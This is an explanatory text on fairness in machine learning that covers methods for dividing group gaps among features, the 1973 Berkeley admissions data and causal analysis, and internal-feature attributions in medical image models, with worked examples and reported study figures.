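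In one example, a decision tree approves people for health insurance based on fitness and income, both of which differ between young and elderly applicants. It approves 69.5% of the young and 16.5% of the elderly, a gap of 0.53. Fitness accounts for 0.355 of the gap, income for 0.098 and the combination for 0.055. The designers then lower the income requirement for less fit applicants, most of whom are elderly, and the gap falls to 0.001. Fitness still contributes 0.322 and the combination 0.07, but income now contributes −0.388, so the change offsets the effect of fitness without removing it.

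Ghosh and colleagues criticise the earlier Shapley methods for approximating the gap inaccurately. Exact Shapley values add up to the gap by construction, so any shortfall comes from sampling or from explaining the model's scores when the gap is measured in its decisions. The shares in the insurance example are also estimates, and add up to about 0.51 rather than 0.53. The variance method divides only the variation within each group, so a feature with one value for all men and another for all women gets no share, however much the model relies on it.

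### Decisions that an auditor cannot repeat

All these calculations except the variance method need a model that the auditor can run on altered records. A university or a welfare office may release only its data and decisions, and a person may have made the final decision. For such cases, Dutta and colleagues offer a measure that needs only the features, the decisions and the protected attribute.

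The gap is the amount of information, in bits, that a decision carries about a person's group. In the example with two identical scores, group membership and ability are each 0 or 1 with equal chances, and each score is their sum. A score of 0 or 2 reveals the group with certainty, and a score of 1 reveals nothing. Half of the applicants score 1, so the score carries half a bit on average. A Shapley calculation that alters the model's inputs assigns the whole half bit to the score the model uses. The new measure counts the information about the group that a feature and the decision share, and assigns a quarter of a bit to each score.

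It can also credit a feature that carries no information about the group by itself. Suppose one score is group plus ability, another is ability alone, and the university subtracts the second from the first, leaving only the group. Both ways of measuring give the first score three-quarters of a bit and the second a quarter. The second gets credit because subtracting it removes ability from the first.

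When the features cannot account for all the information in the decisions, their shares add up to less than the gap. That remainder would have been useful at DUO, where staff picked students by hand, but it could not have shown whether the staff were prejudiced, because facts missing from the data would have increased it too.

The measure misses discrimination that cancels out in the totals. If a university admits the high scorers of one group and the low scorers of the other, it admits half of each group, and the measure assigns zero to both features. An auditor who could alter the inputs would find half a bit for group membership and minus half a bit for the score. Because the result is in bits, it also does not show which group does worse.

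### Subgroups in which a feature matters more

A comparison of men with women can miss a feature that works differently in a smaller group. In *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024) borrow an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork, in which teachers steer bright students in the majority towards finance and those in a minority towards mathematics. A model that uses finance to identify bright students finds most of them but misses those in the minority.

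Chang and colleagues search for such cases automatically. For a given feature, their program looks for the subgroup whose average attribution differs most from the average for everyone. It can define subgroups by several protected attributes at once. This produces too many subgroups to check one by one, so the program treats the search as an optimisation problem. On four datasets, including Folktables, a collection of newer US census data, combinations of attributes revealed larger differences than single attributes in about half the cases.

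In a model trained on the COMPAS data to predict reoffending, the number of prior offences mattered much more for a subgroup made up largely of Native American and African American men, about 9% of the training records. The model was only about 1% less accurate for them, with a false positive rate about 1% higher, so a standard audit might have ignored the difference. Training a separate model for this subgroup reduced the false positive rate for these men by 7.5% and raised accuracy by 7%. The finding could also prompt someone to ask whether the police treat them differently, which would distort both their records and the reoffending label.

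Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in feature importance does not prove unfairness. Any search through thousands of subgroups will also find some extreme differences by chance, so they checked the subgroups on new data, where the differences held up. A court that wanted to use the separate model would have to choose a defendant's model by race, which makes the remedy harder to defend than the search for problems.

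### Significance tests on each feature's share

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues include a margin of error in their chart of attributions, which most such charts omit. They study the gap in true positive rates on the Adult dataset, using a model that combines five standard classifiers and takes age, years of education, weekly work hours and marital status as inputs.

The method has two stages. It begins by treating men and women as the players and dividing the model's true positive rate between them, measured against a random guesser that would find half of the high earners. It then divides each group's amount among the features and subtracts. With only two groups, the opening stage restates the ordinary gap in other units. Converted back, their figures mean that the model found about 84% of the high-earning men and 60% of the high-earning women. The other stage divides this gap of 24 percentage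 points:

| Feature | Share of the gap, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.5 | 18.3 to 24.7 |
| Weekly hours | 14.1 | 10.9 to 17.2 |
| Years of education | 3.4 | −1.8 to 8.5 |
| Marital status | −14.8 | −22.0 to −7.6 |

Age and hours widen the gap, marital status narrows it, and the effect of education could be due to chance. Computing the intervals with the formula took about 8 minutes for all five sharing rules together, whereas the usual method of resampling the records took well over an hour for each rule.

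Surprisingly, marital status favours women here, whereas in Begley's network it was a major source of men's advantage. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the reversal. Begley and colleagues divided the gap in average predictions for everyone, while Amri-Jouidel and colleagues considered only people who actually earned over $50,000. Begley's network also used sex and relationship as inputs, which carry some of the same information as marital status. Nobody has tested which difference is responsible, so the claim that marital status disadvantages women applies only to one model and one criterion and can't yet be extended to the census data in general.

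The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because they include variation from which people ended up in the test data but not from retraining the model. Begley's two networks agreed on over 98% of predictions and still divided the gap differently, so retraining could move a feature's share well outside its interval.

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues also applied a standard correction for equalized odds, after which the remaining gap and all four shares were too small to distinguish from chance. The gap narrowed mostly because the model identified fewer high-earning men. By the same conversion, it identified about 69% of them instead of 84%, while the figure for high-earning women rose from 60% to about 66%.

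### What equal attributions guarantee

If every feature has the same average attribution among men and women, their average predictions also match, because attributions add up to predictions. A model can also reach demographic parity when the average attributions differ, provided the differences cancel out. Begley and colleagues trained a second network to correct the first one's outputs until the gap had almost gone. In the corrected model, marital status and other features still pushed the groups apart, and sex and relationship pushed them back together by nearly the same amount.

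Matching averages are also not enough when a cutoff turns scores into decisions, because one group's scores may be more spread out than the other's.

Mougan and colleagues reply by comparing whole distributions of attributions, not just their averages. If the attributions for all features together have the same distribution in both groups, so do the predictions, since each prediction is the sum of its attributions plus a constant. Ferrara, one of Mougan's co-authors, recommends the inspector based on this idea for finding errors that cancel out. Comparing whole distributions fixes the problem with cutoffs but makes the test stricter than demographic parity, which Mougan and colleagues consider an advantage.

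Another objection, for which Amri-Jouidel and colleagues cite Marques-Silva and Huang, is that Shapley values can credit features that made no difference. Suppose a lender requires both a job and a clean payment record. Half of all applicants have a job, half have a clean record, and the two are independent, so the average approval rate is 25%. An applicant with a clean record but no job is refused, and would have been refused whatever their payment record.

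- If the payment record joins first, the chance of approval rises from 25% to 50%, and the missing job then takes it to zero.
- If the missing job joins first, the chance falls from 25% to zero, and the payment record adds nothing.

The clean payment record gets an average of +12.5 points and the missing job −37.5. These averages are a reasonable account of how each fact changed the applicant's prospects, but they are misleading as advice about what affected the decision, because the payment record played no part in this refusal.

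Amri-Jouidel and colleagues respond by computing five sharing rules from the same family and accepting a result only if at least three agree. On the Adult dataset, four of the five found a significant effect for marital status. But the rules all use the same model and the same averages, and one of them is just the mean of two others, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five separate studies would be. With only two features, as in the loan example, four of the five rules give identical answers, so a vote would confirm the credit given to the payment record.

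### Repairing the training data with attributions

If attributions locate a gap, they might also help to close it. Bian (2025), in *FairSHAP*, uses them to choose which entries in the training data to change. The method works in five steps:

1. Train a model and measure, for each person, how far the output moves when only the protected attribute changes.
2. Match each person with the most similar person in the other group who has the same label.
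3. Use Shapley values to divide the measured movement among the person's features, with the match as the point of comparison.
4. Replace every value whose contribution is at least 0.05 with the match's value.
5. Train a new model on the edited data.

On Adult, this changed about 0.1% of the training data. Bian compared the result with simpler edits, two of which changed about as many values:

| Training data | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Gap in true positive rates |
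|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 87.2% | 18.1 points | 7.4 points |
| Sex removed | 87.2% | 17.7 points | 6.8 points |
| Random changes | 87.2% | 18.4 points | 9.3 points |
| Random changes using matched people | 87.2% | 18.2 points | 7.6 points |
| FairSHAP | 86.9% | 15.6 points | 3.9 points |

FairSHAP cut the demographic parity gap by about a seventh, roughly halved the gap in true positive rates, and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. The parity gap clearly fell by more than it varied between test runs. The true positive result is less certain, since that gap varied by about 2.5 points from run to run. The difference in precision between women and men appeared to grow from 2.8 to 4.7 points, but it varied even more between runs.

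The reason the method works is less clear. It is meant to reduce how much the output changes when only sex changes, and this fell from 0.032 to 0.027. Random changes using matched people reduced it to 0.028 without narrowing the parity gap. The direct effect of sex also fell by only about 0.004, which seems too little to explain a fall of 0.025 in the gap. The edits probably weakened the link between income and features that correlate with sex, and the method does not measure that link.

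Methods that train the model to reduce the gap directly reduce it much more. In Begley and colleagues' experiments, several of these methods brought the demographic parity gap on Adult below half a percentage point at about 83% accuracy, compared with nearly 85% when they allowed a ten-point gap.

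## Berkeley graduate admissions and the causes behind a gap

Dividing a gap among features doesn't show why groups differ on those features, or whether the difference justifies the gap. The standard example, which involves no learned model, is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, for autumn 1973. The graduate school admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied and 35% of the 4,321 women. In 1975, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell found that the gap disappeared, and reversed slightly, when they compared women and men who had applied to the same department.

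### Admission rates by department

Berkeley had 101 graduate departments and programmes, and each chose its own students. The counts for the six largest appear in *The quantification of Simpson's paradox and other contributions to contingency table theory*.

| Department | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| B | 353 of 560 (63%) | 17 of 25 (68%) |
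| C | 120 of 325 (37%) | 202 of 593 (34%) |
| D | 138 of 417 (33%) | 131 of 375 (35%) |
| E | 53 of 191 (28%) | 94 of 393 (24%) |
| F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| All six | 1,198 of 2,691 (45%) | 557 of 1,835 (30%) |

Women had the higher admission rate in four of the six departments, and men led by no more than four points in the other two. Yet men's overall admission rate was 14 points higher. About half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted more than 60% of their applicants.

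Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives an invented example in which the pattern fully reverses. One faculty admits 97% of women and 91% of men, and another admits 33% of women and 20% of men. But 300 of the 1,000 women apply to the stricter faculty, compared with only 100 of the 1,000 men, so the university admits 78% of women and 84% of men. Each overall rate is an average of the two faculties' rates weighted by the share of applicants to each, and those shares differ between women and men.

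Of the 85 departments that Bickel and colleagues could compare, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six significantly fewer men. When they pooled all the departments and accounted for their different admission rates, women had a small but statistically significant advantage. They concluded that the committees had been fair on the whole. In their view, upbringing and schooling had steered women towards fields that were more crowded, less well funded and less likely to lead to good jobs.

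A model trained on these human decisions would raise the same question. If department were its only input, it would predict the department's overall admission rate for every applicant. For the six departments above, its predictions would average 45.1% for men and 29.5% for women. That gap of 15.6 points is larger than the 14.2-point gap in the committees' decisions, because a model without sex as an input cannot reproduce the advantage women had within departments, mainly in A. Any attribution method would assign the whole gap to department.

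### Conditional demographic parity

The model in this example violates demographic parity but satisfies a weaker criterion, conditional demographic parity. If A is sex, D is department and Y = 1 means admission, the criterion is

P(Y = 1 | A = a, D = d) = P(Y = 1 | A = b, D = d) for every department d.

The committees' own decisions came close to satisfying it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1975 analysis as finding too little evidence to conclude that they violated it. That is true of discrimination against women, but department A's admission rate was 20 points higher for women than for men, which is more than chance can plausibly explain.

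Conditional demographic parity is easy to satisfy if the analyst can hold any feature fixed. An analyst who held every input to DUO's risk score fixed would only compare students with identical scores, whatever their origin. DUO's rule would therefore satisfy the criterion, although the Dutch government later apologised for it.

The criterion is therefore useful only if the feature held fixed is a resolving variable, meaning one that the protected attribute influences in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. *Causal Feature Selection for Algorithmic Fairness* (Galhotra, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2022) uses the similar term "admissible". In its loan application example, the type and length of loan are admissible because the applicant chooses them, while a postcode can be a proxy for race. Given a list of admissible features, the paper's program can search for further features that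 are safe to add to a model. But people have to supply the list, because the data do not show which features are admissible.

### Whether department excuses the gap

Applicants chose their departments, and Grabowicz and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to consider a feature fair when it reflects a choice. The committees also had no control over that choice, since a committee in English could not offer anyone a place in engineering. To close the overall gap, departments would have had to admit women at much higher rates than men.

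The admissions figures don't show why women applied where they did. A department might have advertised in a way that discouraged women from applying, or treated earlier women students badly enough for others to hear about it. In that case, holding department fixed would hide the department's own discrimination.

The Berkeley admissions figures do not show why some departments admitted so few people. If every department had admitted the same share of its applicants, women's choice of field would not have lowered their overall admission rate. The number of places depends partly on funding, so a university that gave less money to the fields women preferred could create a large gap between men's and women's admission rates without any committee treating an applicant unfairly.

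Courts do not always accept such an intermediate step as an excuse. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. Black candidates were less likely to have one, and the company had not shown that the jobs required it. Grabowicz and colleagues add that even a legitimate feature's influence must be limited. A bank with a good reason to consider an applicant's neighbourhood could still give it so much weight that it became a substitute for race.

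Researchers have defined fairness in ways that differ on whether applicants' choice of department can justify Berkeley's admissions gap. *Counterfactual fairness* (2020) considers only the direct effect of the protected attribute, and treats Berkeley as a case where women were not discriminated against. An earlier definition by Kusner and colleagues, also called counterfactual fairness, requires that the decision would have been the same if the person's sex, and everything sex influences, had been different. Bhadane and colleagues show that at Berkeley this implies demographic parity, which the university clearly failed.

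### How causal diagrams work

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with an arrow from one variable to another if changing the first would change the second while the other variables in the diagram stayed fixed. The usual diagram for Berkeley has three arrows: sex → department, department → admission and sex → admission. It corresponds to two formulas,

D = f(A, U₁) and Y = g(A, D, U₂),

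where U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects department choice and admission. The arrow from sex to admission is there so that an analyst can test for it. If the committees ignored sex, it drops out.

Three arrangements of arrows matter for tracing a gap:

- In a chain, A → D → Y, the variable in the middle is a mediator. It passes on the influence of A.
- In a fork, A ← Z → Y, the variable Z is a common cause. It makes A and Y rise and fall together even if neither affects the other.
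- In a collision, A → D ← Q, two variables both influence D. If A and Q are otherwise unrelated, they can become related among people with the same D. Suppose a college admits people for either sport or grades. Among its students, those who are poor at sport will tend to have good grades, even if sport and grades are unrelated in the population.

Causal analysis also distinguishes observing a value from setting it. P(Y | A = a) is the distribution of Y among people in group a, while P(Y | do(A = a)) is the distribution of Y if an intervention put everyone in group a. To calculate the second, the analyst deletes all arrows into A in the causal graph and fixes its value. In a fork, where a third variable causes both A and Y, outcomes can differ between groups even though setting A would not change Y.

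A gap can therefore arise through a direct path (A → Y), an indirect path (A → D → Y) or a spurious path (A ← Z → Y). *Fair Enough?* (2023) uses Berkeley to explain the first two. Changing an applicant's sex while keeping her department the same measures the direct effect, and letting the department change as well measures the direct and indirect effects together. Berkeley has no obvious spurious path, because it is hard to think of anything that determines both a person's sex and her chance of admission.

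### Splitting the Berkeley gap by hand

The size of the direct effect follows from the table if nothing unmeasured affects both department choice and admission. For the women who applied, it is

Σ [P(Y = 1 | man, d) − P(Y = 1 | woman, d)] × P(d | woman), added over all departments d.

The calculation keeps the women's applications in the same departments but applies each department's admission rate for men. The six departments would then have admitted 555 women instead of 557, or 30.2% instead of 30.4%. The direct effect is −0.1 points, a tiny advantage for women. The indirect effect is the remaining 14.3 points, the difference between the men's actual rate of 44.5% and 30.2%.

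If each department had admitted men at the same rate as women, 1,389 men would have been admitted instead of 1,198, raising the men's overall rate to 51.6%. In *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998) weight each department's admission rates by its total number of applicants, which gives averages of 39% for men and 43% for women.

| Departments weighted by | Difference within departments | Difference from where people applied |
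|---|---|---|
| Women's applications | 0.1 points in women's favour | 14.3 points in men's favour |
| All applications | 4.3 points in women's favour | 18.4 points in men's favour |
| Men's applications | 7.1 points in women's favour | 21.3 points in men's favour |

Each row adds up to the same gap of 14.2 points, apart from rounding, and none shows a direct effect against women. The rows differ mostly because of department A, where women were admitted at a much higher rate than men but few women applied. That department accounts for 168 of the 191 extra men in the last calculation, and the women's rate there is based on only 108 applicants.

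Bhadane and colleagues point out that a direct effect near zero can conceal opposite effects in different departments. If each department had admitted women at its rate for men, departments C and E together would have admitted 32 more women, and the other four would have admitted 34 fewer in total. The differences in C and E are small enough to be due to chance, but an analyst would have to look at each department to know that.

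### Spurious effects

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, first separate the part of a gap that the protected attribute causes from the spurious part, and then divide the causal part into direct and indirect effects. An earlier formula by Zhang and Bareinboim, which *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) describes, shows why the parts add up. Write Y_b for the outcome a person would have had as a member of group b, and W for the mediators. The gap between groups a and b is then the sum of

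- the spurious effect, P(Y_b | a) − P(Y | b)
- the indirect effect, P(Y_b with the W of group a | a) − P(Y_b | a)
- the direct effect, P(Y | a) − P(Y_b with the W of group a | a).

All terms except P(Y | a) and P(Y | b) cancel, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

Suppose growing up in the north, where schools are better, raises a candidate's exam score by an average of 10 points, and attending a religious school raises it by 4. Examiners also add 1 point for members of a certain faith. Growing up in the north makes people more likely to belong to this faith, so 70% of members come from there, compared with 40% of other candidates. Belonging to the faith makes people more likely to attend a religious school, and 60% of members did, compared with 10% of other candidates.

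- Spurious: 10 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 3 points
- Indirect: 4 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 2 points
- Direct: 1 point

Members score 6 points higher than non-members on average. But a member who had grown up in the same place without the faith would have scored only 3 points lower, because she would still have had the better schools.

"Spurious" means that the protected attribute does not cause this part of the gap, but the gap is still real and may be unfair. Southern candidates in the example have good reason to complain about their schools. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) goes further and calls a predictor unfair if any of the three effects is not zero. That rule makes no exception for a resolving variable, so the model that predicted Berkeley admissions from department alone would be unfair.

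### Assigning a gap to paths

In the exam example, feature attribution would give the same three numbers, because each feature lies on only one path. The results differ when one feature influences another. A Shapley chart then shows which feature finally moved the prediction, but not how the difference between groups reached that feature.

Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition*, assign the gap to whole paths instead. Their method has four steps:

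1. Draw a causal diagram of the features, or have a program learn one from the data.
2. Find every path from the protected attribute to the prediction that contains no collision. This includes spurious paths, which run against some of the arrows.
3. Treat the paths as the players in a Shapley calculation. A path that has joined carries the person's actual group, and one that has not carries a group drawn at random. The features change accordingly, and the model makes its prediction from them.
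4. Calculate each path's share of the gap in the same way as a feature's share.

They applied this to a model that predicted whether 14,704 participants in a US health survey would survive for 15 years. The model predicted survival more often for white participants than for others. Economic status, measured by a poverty index and eligibility for food programmes, contributed most to this gap. Part of its effect came through the sedimentation rate, a blood measure of inflammation.

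| Method | Economic status | Sedimentation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | 3.18 points | 0.99 points |
| Shapley values with causes added before their effects | 3.55 points | 0.61 points |
| Paths | 3.24 points straight to the prediction, and 0.31 through sedimentation rate | 0.60 points not involving economic status |

Adding causes first credits economic status with everything it influences, and its 3.55 is exactly the sum of its two paths. Only the path method shows the 0.31 separately. This helps someone choose between treating inflammation and reducing poverty, although the amount is small in this model.

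Earlier methods based on causal paths counted only paths that follow the arrows in the causal graph, so the contributions did not add up to the gap. When Pan and colleagues tested one of these methods, its total differed from the gap by 23% or 29% on the Adult census data, depending on the model, and by 59% or 66% on the COMPAS data. The totals from their own method were off by 7% to 10% on Adult and 6% to 15% on COMPAS. Age may explain much of the earlier method's error on COMPAS, since white defendants in the data are older on average and race does not cause age.

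Parts that add up to the gap can still be wrong individually. Pan and colleagues could check each path's share only on simulated data, where they knew the true diagram. Their typical error there was 6% to 10% of the size of the true contributions, compared with 7% to 20% for the earlier method. For the census and health data, they borrowed diagrams from previous studies. For COMPAS, they used a program to learn a diagram, then corrected some of its arrows using their knowledge of the subject. When they couldn't tell from the data which of two features influenced the other, they merged them.

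Pan and colleagues also tried to narrow gaps by removing paths that contributed a lot to the gap and little to accuracy. On the Adult dataset, most of the gap ran through a single path, and removing it also noticeably reduced accuracy. In the health data, one version kept the path through economic status and a path through blood cell counts because they favoured opposite groups and partly cancelled out. Pan and colleagues call this odd and attribute it to measuring fairness with a single number.

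### Unmeasured causes

The statistician William Kruskal raised the main objection to the Berkeley analysis in an exchange with Bickel. If something unrecorded affects both where people apply and whether they get in, comparing applicants within a department can give the wrong answer. Sex and the unrecorded cause both influence the choice of department, so they become related among people who apply to the same one.

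Suppose a department admits 80% of strong male applicants and 40% of weak ones, but only 60% of strong female applicants and 20% of weak ones. A woman's chance of admission is then 20 percentage points lower than that of an equally strong man. Suppose also that women have heard the department is hostile, so only strong women apply, while half of the male applicants are strong. The department then admits 60% of each sex and satisfies conditional demographic parity despite the discrimination. The Berkeley counts don't include applicants' ability, so they can't rule out this kind of discrimination.

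Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such causes. It assumes that sex is unrelated to them in the population as a whole, and it uses an inequality that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. If sex affects admission only through department, then for every department d,

(larger of the two sexes' values of P(D = d and admitted | sex)) + (larger of their values of P(D = d and rejected | sex)) ≤ 1.

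Among the six largest departments, this sum is highest for department C, at 0.11 + 0.21 = 0.32, so the inequality holds easily. It would have held even if department C had admitted every man and rejected every woman. Since 12% of men and 32% of women applied there, the sum would then have been 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44. An unmeasured cause could in principle explain even that outcome, if the department would have rejected the same women had they been men.

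Bhadane and colleagues proved that, in this setting, any data that satisfy the inequalities are compatible with no direct effect, so a better test of the same kind would not help. If unmeasured causes can have any strength, the Berkeley counts can neither prove nor rule out discrimination.

Few people would believe in a hidden cause strong enough to explain a department that rejected every woman. A more practical approach is sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to overturn a result. Researchers can also collect the missing data, such as grades and test scores. Answering more detailed questions usually requires more assumptions. *Fair Enough?* notes that effects on individuals or small groups are more informative than average effects, but harder to calculate from observed data alone.

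Critics also object that analysts assume the causal diagram instead of discovering it. Defenders can reply that a diagram at least makes the assumptions visible, so others can challenge them. Bickel's comparison within departments also assumed that no important common cause was missing, but the assumption was easier to overlook without a diagram. Feature attribution needs no causal diagram if the question is only what a model does with its inputs.

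### Whether sex and race can be causes

Even if researchers could measure everything, calculating an effect of sex would still require them to imagine the same applicant with a different sex. The statistician Paul Holland argued in 1986 that something can be a cause only if it could in principle be manipulated, and that attributes such as sex and race do not qualify.

In 2020, the philosopher Lily Hu and the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued that many of the social consequences a causal diagram attributes to sex are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a particular society. If being steered away from engineering was part of being a woman in 1973, a diagram with an arrow from sex to department mistakes part of being a woman for an effect of it. No one could then change an applicant's sex while keeping the rest of her social position fixed. The same argument underlies the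 objection to adjusting for income when comparing Black and white loan applicants.

One way to define the direct effect of sex on admission, without requiring anyone to change sex, is to change only what the decision-maker sees. Pearl describes an experiment in which women apply to their preferred departments but state on the application form that they are men. Researchers run similar experiments when they send employers identical applications under different names. This method does not define the indirect effect, because what an applicant states on the form has no influence on which subject she came to prefer years earlier.

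To study the indirect effect, defenders of causal analysis can replace sex with narrower causes that can be changed, such as the advice girls receive at school or how a department treats its women students. This gives up the idea of a single effect of sex, but it identifies something a school or university could do differently.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument still applies to the experiment with application forms. Two identical forms may not represent equal achievements if a woman had to overcome more obstacles to earn the same physics degree. A committee that treated the forms identically would show no direct effect of sex, but people could still disagree about whether it treated the applicants fairly.

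## Medical images and job applications, where features have no names

An analyst of the Berkeley figures could hold department fixed because the records had a column for it, but photographs and résumés have no such columns. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high is a list of 150,528 numbers, and the number at a given position can describe skin in one picture and a hair in the next. Changing the number at that position in every picture, as the journalists did with Rotterdam's inputs, would show nothing useful.

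Models of images and text usually work in two stages. An encoder turns the pixels or words into a few hundred or a few thousand internal features, and a final layer combines these into a prediction. Engineers choose the number of internal features, but training determines what each one represents, and none has a label. An analyst can trace a gap in predictions between groups by changing part of the input, such as an object in a picture or a name on a résumé, or by measuring and editing the internal features.

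### Gaps in more than two categories

Medical image models often choose among several diagnoses, and each diagnosis has its own gap. The class-wise gap for category k is the difference between two groups in how often the model predicts it:

gap for k = P(Ŷ = k | A = a) − P(Ŷ = k | A = b).

Suppose a model sorts photographs of skin growths into three categories.

| Predicted category | Men | Women | Gap |
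|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 16% | 10% | +6 points |
| Harmless mole | 60% | 70% | −10 points |
| Other | 24% | 20% | +4 points |

The gaps add up to zero because each person gets exactly one category, so each group's rates add up to 100%. Averaging the signed gaps would therefore give zero for any model. Half the sum of their sizes, here 10 points, is more informative because it is the smallest share of one group whose predictions would have to change for the rates to match.

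Closing one gap therefore changes at least one other. If engineers lower the share of men predicted to have melanoma to 10%, 6% of men need a different prediction. Moving them all to "harmless mole" narrows the gap in that category to 4 points, but those men are sent home. Moving them all to "other" widens the gap in that category to 10 points.

Attributions follow the same rule. A model's probabilities for all categories add up to 1 for every person, so a feature's Shapley values for those categories add up to zero. A feature that contributes 3 points to the melanoma gap contributes −3 points to the other gaps combined. The rule doesn't hold for models that can give one patient several diagnoses, such as pneumonia and a broken rib on the same X-ray. It also doesn't apply to gaps in true positive rates, since a model can miss every disease more often in one group.

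### Tracing a diagnosis to a cue in the picture

Medical images can reveal a patient's sex or race, and models may use this information as a shortcut, as Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026) note in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*. Other shortcuts come from how the picture was taken. Suppose doctors lay a ruler beside growths that worry them, and a ruler appears in 35% of the men's pictures and 15% of the women's. To find out whether the ruler contributes to the melanoma gap, an analyst can add one to pictures without it, remove it from pictures that have it, and run the model on both versions.

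If a ruler raises the rate of melanoma predictions by 15 points in both groups, it accounts for 15 × (0.35 − 0.15) = 3 of the 6 points. The calculation is the same as for an additive score, with the cue's measured effect in place of a weight. If all the extra melanoma predictions would otherwise have been "harmless mole", the ruler also accounts for −3 of the −10 points for "harmless mole".

Painting out a ruler can mislead, because it may leave a smudge that changes the prediction. The analyst can check for this by painting over a patch of plain skin of the same size. The test also requires somebody to suspect the ruler first, and some cues, such as a clinic's lighting, are hard to remove. Even then, a changed prediction doesn't show that using the ruler is a mistake. A ruler does predict melanoma in a clinic where doctors measure only worrying growths, but the same model would raise false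 alarms in a clinic where they measure every growth.

*Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) describes a case that Stock and Cissé found in ImageNet. Black and white people appeared about equally often in its basketball pictures. But Black people appeared in 78% of the pictures that a model labelled "basketball", and white people in 44% (some pictures contained both). White people appeared in 90% of the basketball pictures the model got wrong, and Black people in 20%. This suggests that the model used the players' appearance as a cue for the sport, though only an edit like the one with the ruler could confirm it.

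### Contributions that cancel inside a medical model

If nobody can name the cue, an analyst can still divide the gap among the internal features. Özbulak and colleagues do this for models whose final layer is a weighted sum. With internal features z₁ to z_D, weights w₁ to w_D and a constant b, the score is

s = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_Dz_D + b,

and the contribution of dimension k is w_k z_k. They compare each group with everyone who has the same true diagnosis, following equalized odds:

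gap in score = Σ (mean of w_k z_k in the group − mean of w_k z_k among everyone with that diagnosis).

The encoder can be as complicated as its designers like, because the calculation starts from its outputs. In an invented example with three dimensions, the differences are +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1. The score gap is only 0.2, but the sizes of the differences add up to 1.0. The cancellation ratio is the fraction that disappears in the sum:

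C = 1 − (size of the score gap) / (sum of the sizes of the differences) = 1 − 0.2/1.0 = 0.8.

Planted errors cancelled in the same way in the simulated lender, but there each bar had a name.

The researchers trained 960 models on two collections of medical images. HAM10000 contains close-up photographs of skin growths, which the models classified as malignant or benign, and the researchers compared women with men. Harvard-GF contains maps of the thickness of a nerve layer in the eye, which the models used to detect glaucoma, and the researchers compared Asian, Black and white patients. Some models were trained with one of three versions of a penalty in the loss for unequal outputs. Others had a further penalty for unequal contributions. The table gives the range across the three versions.

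| Measure | Skin, outputs only | Skin, both penalties | Eye, outputs only | Eye, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds gap, in points | 5.5–6.0 | 3.7–4.2 | 7.2–8.3 | 6.1–7.2 |
| Sum of the differences in contributions | 0.38–0.46 | 0.18–0.26 | 0.27–0.30 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Cancellation ratio | 0.63–0.78 | 0.35–0.45 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.29–0.46 |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.1–82.4% | 82.0–82.2% | 77.1–78.0% | 77.5–78.3% |

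Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on ill patients and its accuracy on healthy patients. When training penalised only the outputs, most of the differences in contributions cancelled out before they reached the score. The extra penalty reduced both this cancellation and the equalized odds gap, while accuracy hardly changed.

The improvement in the equalized odds gap is less certain than it looks because Özbulak and colleagues used the test data to pick the best result from each family of models. A family with both penalties had 25 combinations of settings to pick from, while one with only an output penalty had five, so chance alone would favour the larger family. The average scores also did not consistently move closer together. On the skin pictures, multiplying the published figures back gives a score gap of about 0.11 with or without the extra penalty in one version.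 With the penalty, the gap is smaller in the second version and larger in the third.

The cancellation ratio also depends on how the encoder divides information among its features. One model could add two internal features on which the groups differ by +0.5 and −0.4. In another, the encoder could do that addition itself and pass on a single feature on which the groups differ by 0.1. Both models give every patient the same score, but the ratio is 0.89 for the first and zero for the second. The same problem arose with the two education columns in the census data, but those could be grouped because they obviously belonged together, whereas internal features have no names to show which ones to group.

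Popoola and Sheppard would call it "procedural bias" when a model reaches equal outputs by different reasoning. In their example, two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group both get the loan, but the model penalises one more for debt and rewards the other more for income. This complaint is convincing for two otherwise identical applicants but weaker for group averages in medicine. A disease may look different in women and men, and an accurate model would then use different evidence for each.

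### How training can overuse weak features

Internal features can also distort predictions without any unequal treatment in the data. Leino and colleagues studied bias amplification, in which a model predicts a category more often than it occurs. For a yes-or-no prediction, they define it as the average of Ŷ − Y, so a model that predicts "yes" for 70% of people when the true share is 50% has an amplification of 20 points. In one collection of photographs they cite, women were twice as likely as men to be shown cooking, but in a model's predictions they were five times as likely.

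Some amplification is necessary for the most accurate predictions. When the features give little information about a case, the best guess is the more common category. Suppose 75% of cases are "yes" and the averages of the two categories are only half a standard deviation apart. According to a formula the researchers derive, the most accurate possible rule predicts "yes" about 99% of the time, and any correction would cause more mistakes.

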